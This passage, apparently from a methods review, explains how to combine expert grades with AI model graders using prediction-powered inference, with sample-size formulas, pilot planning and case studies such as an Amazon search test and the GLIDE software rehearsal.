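Hisada and colleagues' results show the same problem with real graders. All nine setups agreed with the settled verdicts better than the two physicians agreed with each other. (Each physician agreed with the settled verdicts better than any model did, but the physicians had an advantage because their own verdicts helped determine the settled ones.) Yet one of the nine, GPT-6.1-Sol, was 22 points too strict. A model grader that replaces many experts applies the same leaning to every answer, whereas the experts' individual leanings would largely cancel out.

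Replacement therefore makes more sense for verdicts on single answers, or for quick checks during development, than for a published pass rate. Kim objects that evaluators usually discard the expert grades once the model grader has passed validation. If the experts graded a random sample of the evaluated model's answers, those grades could be used directly in PPI. In the running example, 300 expert grades, each on a different answer, would give an interval of plus or minus 4 points, and evaluators wouldn't need to decide whether the grader is good enough to replace an expert.

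An evaluator who only wants to know how closely a model grader's scores track human grades can collect fewer human grades. Unell and colleagues draw 20 random sets of answers and, in each set, correlate the grader's scores with those of other AI models. People then grade the set in which this correlation is closest to its value for all the answers. The method needed 32.5% fewer human grades than random selection for the same accuracy, and saved up to $1,041.67 on a medical dataset. Because the set is not a simple random sample, the evaluator should not reuse its grades for PPI.

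## How many expert grades to plan for, and what teams have done in practice

Kim complains that evaluators who check a model grader against people seldom justify their sample size, and proposes that they calculate how many expert grades they need before collecting any, as clinical trial researchers do with patients. For this, the evaluator needs a target and advance guesses of the pass rate and ρ².

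### The calculation

The first step ignores the model grader. If p is the expected pass rate and m is the margin of error the evaluator will accept, experts working alone need

n* = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

grades. For a pass rate of 70% and a margin of 5 points, n* is 323. An evaluator with no idea of the pass rate can assume 50%, which gives the largest number, 385.

The second step reduces n* to allow for the model grades. Kim's formula can be rearranged to

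expert grades needed = n* × (1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² × n*/N),

where N is the number of answers with model grades, including those the experts also grade. In Kim's own example, the target is worth 200 expert grades, ρ² is 0.70 and the model grader scores 2,000 answers. The formula gives 60 / 0.93, or about 65 expert grades. If the evaluator can afford 100 expert grades, 400 model-graded answers are enough.

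Because the savings have a ceiling, the numerator, n* × (1 − ρ²), is the minimum number of expert grades needed, however many answers are available. This minimum is 60 in Kim's example. In the running example, where ρ² is 0.375, it is 202 for a 5-point margin, but with the 2,000 answers available, 215 expert grades are needed.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) derives an equivalent formula for studies that test for a difference. These studies set a target for *power*, the chance of detecting a real difference. A study with a 5-point margin of error would detect a true 5-point difference only about half the time, because about half of all estimates fall below the true value. Reaching the customary 80% power requires a standard error no larger than the difference divided by 2.8, which takes about twice as many grades.

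When two models answer the same questions, the calculation uses the difference between their grades on each question:

n* = 7.85 × (d − Δ²) / Δ²,

where Δ is the gap to detect, d is the share of questions on which one model passes and the other fails, and 7.85 is 2.8 squared, before rounding. If d is 20% and the gap is 3 points, experts need to grade both models on 1,737 questions, which makes 3,474 grades.

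The second step must then also use the ρ² for differences, which can be much lower than the ρ² for either model alone. When the running example's grader makes independent mistakes on the two models, the ρ² for the 3-point gap is only 0.22.

The table gives the total number of expert grades needed for several targets, with that grader throughout. In the last three rows, the better model has a 70% pass rate, power is 80%, and each question needs two grades.

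| Target | Experts alone | With 2,000 answers per model | With unlimited model grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate within 10 points | 81 | 52 | 51 |
| Pass rate within 5 points | 323 | 215 | 202 |
| Pass rate within 3 points | 897 | 674 | 561 |
| 10-point gap, models differ on 30% of questions | 456 | 338 | 328 |
| 5-point gap, models differ on 20% | 1,242 | 1,042 | 974 |
| 3-point gap, models differ on 20% | 3,474 | 3,350 | 2,714 |

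The model grader helps least when the gap is small, which is when the evaluator needs the most expert grades. To detect a 3-point gap with 2,000 questions, experts have to grade 1,675 of them, and the model grader can add little with the remaining 325. A larger pool of questions would reduce the number of expert grades needed, but only to a minimum that applies however large the pool is.

Chen, Guo and Li give a more extreme example from biology, where they wanted to compare the shares of two types of pancreatic cell using a predictor with a ρ² of 0.97. With unlimited unlabelled cells, they would have needed only about 3% of the 785 labels required without predictions. With 500 unlabelled cells, they still needed 325 labels. In their simulations, most of the gain came from the first 10 to 20 ungraded answers per graded one.

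Ranking many models takes even more grades. Eight models make 28 pairs, and keeping the chance of any false alarm among them to at most 5% requires a stricter test for each pair. The simplest correction divides the 5% by 28, and each comparison then needs about twice as many questions. Arawjo compared eight prompts for sorting support tickets whose correct answers were known. Picking the prompt that scored highest on only 20 random tickets gave a suboptimal one 43% of the time.

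### Guessing ρ² before the experts start

An evaluator may already know something about the grader. If earlier work reports how often it passes good and bad answers, then

ρ² = θ × (1 − θ) × J² / (q × (1 − q)),

where θ is the expected pass rate, J is the gap between the grader's two pass rates, and q is the share of all answers that the grader passes. For the running example this is 0.21 × 0.36 / 0.2016, or 0.375. The medical comparisons suggest that something between 0.3 and 0.6 is realistic for expert work. Rare outcomes are an exception. Chen, Guo and Li looked at skin images of which 1.8% showed melanoma, and even their best classifier, which separated the two groups fairly well, reduced the labels needed only from 1,334 to 1,296.

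Otherwise the evaluator needs a pilot, in which experts first grade a small random sample. Kim warns that a pilot can overestimate ρ² because it is small or unrepresentative, or because someone has tuned the grader on it. The next table shows how an overestimate affects a planned margin of 5 points when the true ρ² is 0.375 and model grades are unlimited.

| ρ² in the pilot | Expert grades planned | Margin achieved, points |
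|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 243 | 4.6 |
| 0.375 | 202 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 162 | 5.6 |
| 0.6 | 130 | 6.2 |
| 0.7 | 97 | 7.2 |

With 50 pilot grades, roughly one pilot in ten would give an estimated ρ² of 0.6 or more for this grader. An evaluator who planned from such a pilot would still get a valid final interval, because the calculation uses the grades the experts gave. But the interval would be wider than planned, and by then the experts may have moved on to other work.

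The same error does more harm in Kim's example. If the true ρ² is 0.5 instead of 0.7, the 65 expert grades and 2,000 model grades are worth about 126 expert grades, not the 200 the evaluator expected.

Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low ρ², or repeating the calculation over a plausible range. In the table, planning with 0.25 costs 41 more grades than necessary, which seems a fair price. The evaluator can also let the pilot grades count towards the total, provided that they come from a random sample of the same answers and nobody has changed the grader since. (Choosing the final sample size from those same grades can make the interval slightly too narrow.)

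Chen, Guo and Li tested whether studies planned from a pilot reach their target power. They planned studies on three biomedical datasets, including the cells and the skin images, and ran each plan 500 times on held-out data. The plans that used predictions reached a power of 81% to 87%, against a target of 80%. This supports the formula, but their pilots had between 727 and 5,090 labels, and an evaluator who could collect that many expert grades for a pilot would not need the model grader.

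A plan also needs a minimum number of grades, because error bars become unreliable when there are few. Arawjo advises at least 30 human labels for each model or condition. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Martinon, Merad and Raki, 2026) sets a threshold of about 50 for the usual confidence intervals and applies it to each stratum separately. By either rule, the 52 grades in the first row of the planning table are near the bottom of the useful range.

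The way grades are split between strata can lower the total needed a little or raise it a lot. Kim considers 1,000 answers in two equal groups, with a ρ² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other, and a target equivalent to 200 expert grades. Sampling both groups at the same rate takes about 101 grades. The best split takes 94, with 33 in the more predictable group and 61 in the other. Giving the predictable group 150 grades and the other 45 would take 195 to reach the same target.

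### Hours, days and rounds

Suppose ten experts each grade for an hour every working day, and one grade takes an hour, which is roughly how long the experts in GDPval spent on a comparison. They would produce 50 grades a week. Estimating the running example's pass rate to within 5 points would take them six and a half weeks without the model grader, or a little over four weeks with it. At the oncologist's top rate of $500 an hour, the 108 grades saved would have cost $54,000. Finding the 3-point gap would take the same ten people 67 weeks even with the model grader, and by then newer models would probably have replaced both of the models being compared.

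These figures assume that everyone works in parallel. With a fixed sample, the evaluator can send out all 215 answers on the first morning and collect the last grade 22 working days later.

Adaptive selection interrupts grading because the evaluator has to see some grades before choosing the next answers. If the method updates after every grade, only one of the ten experts can work at a time. If each grade takes a day to come back, 215 grades take 215 working days, or about ten months. Grading in batches is more practical. Five rounds of 43 grades take 25 days, and if the evaluator needs two days between rounds to chase late grades and select the next batch, the total is 33 days. Adaptive selection would have to cut the number of grades by about a third to finish as early as the fixed sample. For the running example's grader, it had no advantage over two simple strata.

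Many ways of choosing which answers the experts grade involve no waiting, because the evaluator can work out strata, or selection probabilities based on the model grader's confidence, from the model grades alone before any expert starts. However, some of these methods decide on each answer independently, so the number of expert grades is random. Martinon and colleagues note that their active sampler meets its budget only on average. With a budget of 100 out of 2,000 answers, the experts might receive from about 80 to 120, and the evaluator needs to have booked enough of their time.

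Working in rounds also tempts evaluators to stop as soon as the result looks clear. The usual 5% false-positive rate applies to a single test at the end. If evaluators test for a difference after each of five equal rounds and stop at the first significant result, the rate rises to about 14%. Special methods allow repeated testing, but Martinon and colleagues list them as future work for their software. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most research that applies PPI to AI evaluation assumes that the choice of what to grade does not depend on the grades already collected. Evaluators should therefore fix the number of grades once the pilot is over, unless they use a method designed for repeated testing.

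### Amazon's search test

The best-documented practical use is in online shopping. *PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) describes an Amazon service in India where many customers search in a mixture of Hindi and English. The team had two candidate systems for rewriting these queries with a language model before the search. The simpler one translated the query and corrected mistakes. The other also preserved Indian terms, such as "kurti", that appear in the product catalogue. The team had no dedicated annotators and only a few days before launch.

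Divekar and Majumder estimated the share of top search results that are relevant to the query. People judge single products, but the average is over queries, so the method first converts the model grader's probabilities for the products into an expected score for each query. It then applies weighted PPI.

They first tested it on a public dataset where people had already judged the results. With only 30 labelled queries, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding grades from Claude 3 Sonnet on 60,000 other queries lowered it to 3.50. That is a savings factor of 1.6, the same as the ceiling in the running example, so the 30 labels gave the same precision as about 48 labels alone.

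That result is less reliable than it looks. Another table in the paper gives 4.45 for what appears to be the same setup, which would mean no improvement. It also gives 3.67 with 3,000 model-graded queries and 3.45 with 300. More model grades should not make the estimate worse, so the differences are probably noise. The paper's plots of the estimates use 50 random sets of labelled queries, and a standard error calculated from 50 repetitions is uncertain by about 10%.

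The model grades for 60,000 queries cost $946. In the later production test, people labelled 100 queries in two hours, so the 18 extra labels would have taken about 22 minutes at that pace. For search results, labelling more queries would have been much cheaper. If each label had taken an hour of an oncologist's time, spending $946 on model grades would have saved $9,000 in labelling. Divekar and Majumder recommend using no more than about 100 model-graded queries per labelled query, because they saw no benefit beyond that.

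For the real decision, Divekar and Majumder combined the 100 labelled queries with model grades for 8,400 others. They then ran an A/B test, which assigns customers to systems at random. The simpler system raised daily sales by 4.07% and the other by 1.74%. They report that they had correctly predicted the winner from their estimates.

The published estimates support this only weakly. The table shows the simpler system's lead over the other in percentage points, calculated from the paper's figures. The strict measure counts partly relevant products as irrelevant, and the loose one counts them as relevant.

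| Measure | Human labels alone | Model grades alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, top result | +2.0 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Strict, top 2 | +1.5 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Strict, top 4 | +2.1 | −0.3 | +0.9 |
| Loose, top result | +1.0 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| Loose, top 2 | +0.5 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| Loose, top 4 | +0.3 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

The combined estimate ranks the eventual winner first on three of the six measures, compared with all six for the 100 human labels alone and none for the model grades alone. This does not prove that the team should have ignored the model grader, because all six human figures come from the same 100 queries and so count as one piece of evidence. The model grades indicated that those queries happened to favour the simpler system, so PPI removed most of that system's lead, and this adjustment may have been right.

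More likely, 100 queries were too few to separate the two systems by any method. The paper gives no margins of error for these gaps. If the two systems' scores on a single query typically differed by 20 points, the gap estimated from 100 labelled queries would have a standard error of 2 points, about as large as the biggest lead in the table. But both systems scored 2.6 to 5 points above the existing search on every measure in the combined estimates, and both also improved on it in the A/B test.

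In a later summary, *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) says that model grades alone could not distinguish the systems and that the correction restored this ability. The table does not support this claim for the two new systems.

Even a clear success would be only one case, and a random choice among the three options would have picked the winner a third of the time. One correct choice in one attempt rules out, with 95% confidence, only success rates below 5%. Ten correct choices in ten attempts would rule out rates below 74%, but ten published successes would be weaker evidence because teams are more likely to write up launches that went well. The A/B test also measured sales, which depend on more than the relevance of search results. The Amazon case does show that a team under time pressure can collect a usable set of labels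 in an afternoon, at least when each label takes about a minute.

### A rehearsal with expert labels

Hiding labels that already exist gives better evidence about precision, because the evaluator knows the right answer and can repeat the exercise. Martinon and colleagues did this to demonstrate GLIDE, their open-source software for planning and analysing such evaluations. They used 568 conversations between users and AI agents. Experts had judged whether the agent's behaviour in each conversation created a security risk, and found one in 52.5% of them. The model grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found one in 65.5%, a bias of 13 percentage points. Its correlation with the experts was 0.59, so ρ² was about 0.35.

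In each of 1,000 repetitions, the software saw 100 of the expert labels. With weighted PPI, these were worth 143 labels, close to the 140 that the planning formula predicts. Choosing conversations by the grader's stated confidence raised this to 148. Sampling separately from five areas of use, such as finance and programming, raised it to 157. All three methods gave intervals with the right coverage. Stratifying by area left about 20 labels in each, fewer than the 50 that Martinon and colleagues recommend, so their rule may be stricter than necessary for data like these.

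This setup, with expert judgments, a recent grader and a budget of 100, is close to what an evaluator of a new model would face. The savings were modest. A team paying for an hour of expert time per conversation would have saved 43 to 57 hours.

### Institutes and frontier developers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has proposed another way to combine human and model grades, using Bayesian generalised linear models, which extend ordinary regression to pass-or-fail grades and preferences. The analyst models each grade as depending on who gave it, which AI model wrote the answer, and features of the answer, such as its length. The fitted model estimates answer quality and grader biases together. *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* presents a framework of this kind for assessing capabilities and risks.

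A regression gives the evaluator more information than PPI about why the grader is wrong, but it can adjust only for the causes of error that the analyst has included. PPI doesn't require the analyst to specify those causes.

The research organisation RAND tested ways to improve model graders on four open-ended benchmarks, covering persuasive essays, specialised biology and resistance to harmful requests. The best method, which used a single rubric, reduced the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points on a normalised scale. It did at least as well as a small pilot group of non-experts, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

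Under the planning formula, raising the running example's ρ² from 0.375 to 0.5 would lower the minimum number of expert grades needed for a 5-point margin from 202 to 162. At $500 a grade, that would save $20,000 per model evaluated. An evaluator can compare this saving with the cost of the separate expert grades needed to improve the grader.

Arawjo describes PPI as little used in applied research. A full-text search of the ACM's digital library, a major collection of computing papers, found only 10 that mention it, and researchers Arawjo spoke to in several fields seemed not to know of it. Arawjo also cites a survey of more than 400 papers on AI benchmarks in which only 16% reported any statistics.

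Frontier developers also appear not to have published a pass rate corrected in this way in any system card, the report they issue with a new model. However, nobody seems to have checked every card, and developers may use such corrections internally without saying so.

Readers could work out how many expert grades an automated grader would save from the items on Arawjo's reporting checklist, but not from agreement figures like GDPval's. The checklist includes the grader's exact version and prompt, how the evaluators sampled the answers for human grading, who the human graders were and how well they agreed, and confirmation that nobody tuned the grader on the same grades. It also includes ρ² and the number of human grades that the combined estimate is worth, both of which any team that has run the correction already has.
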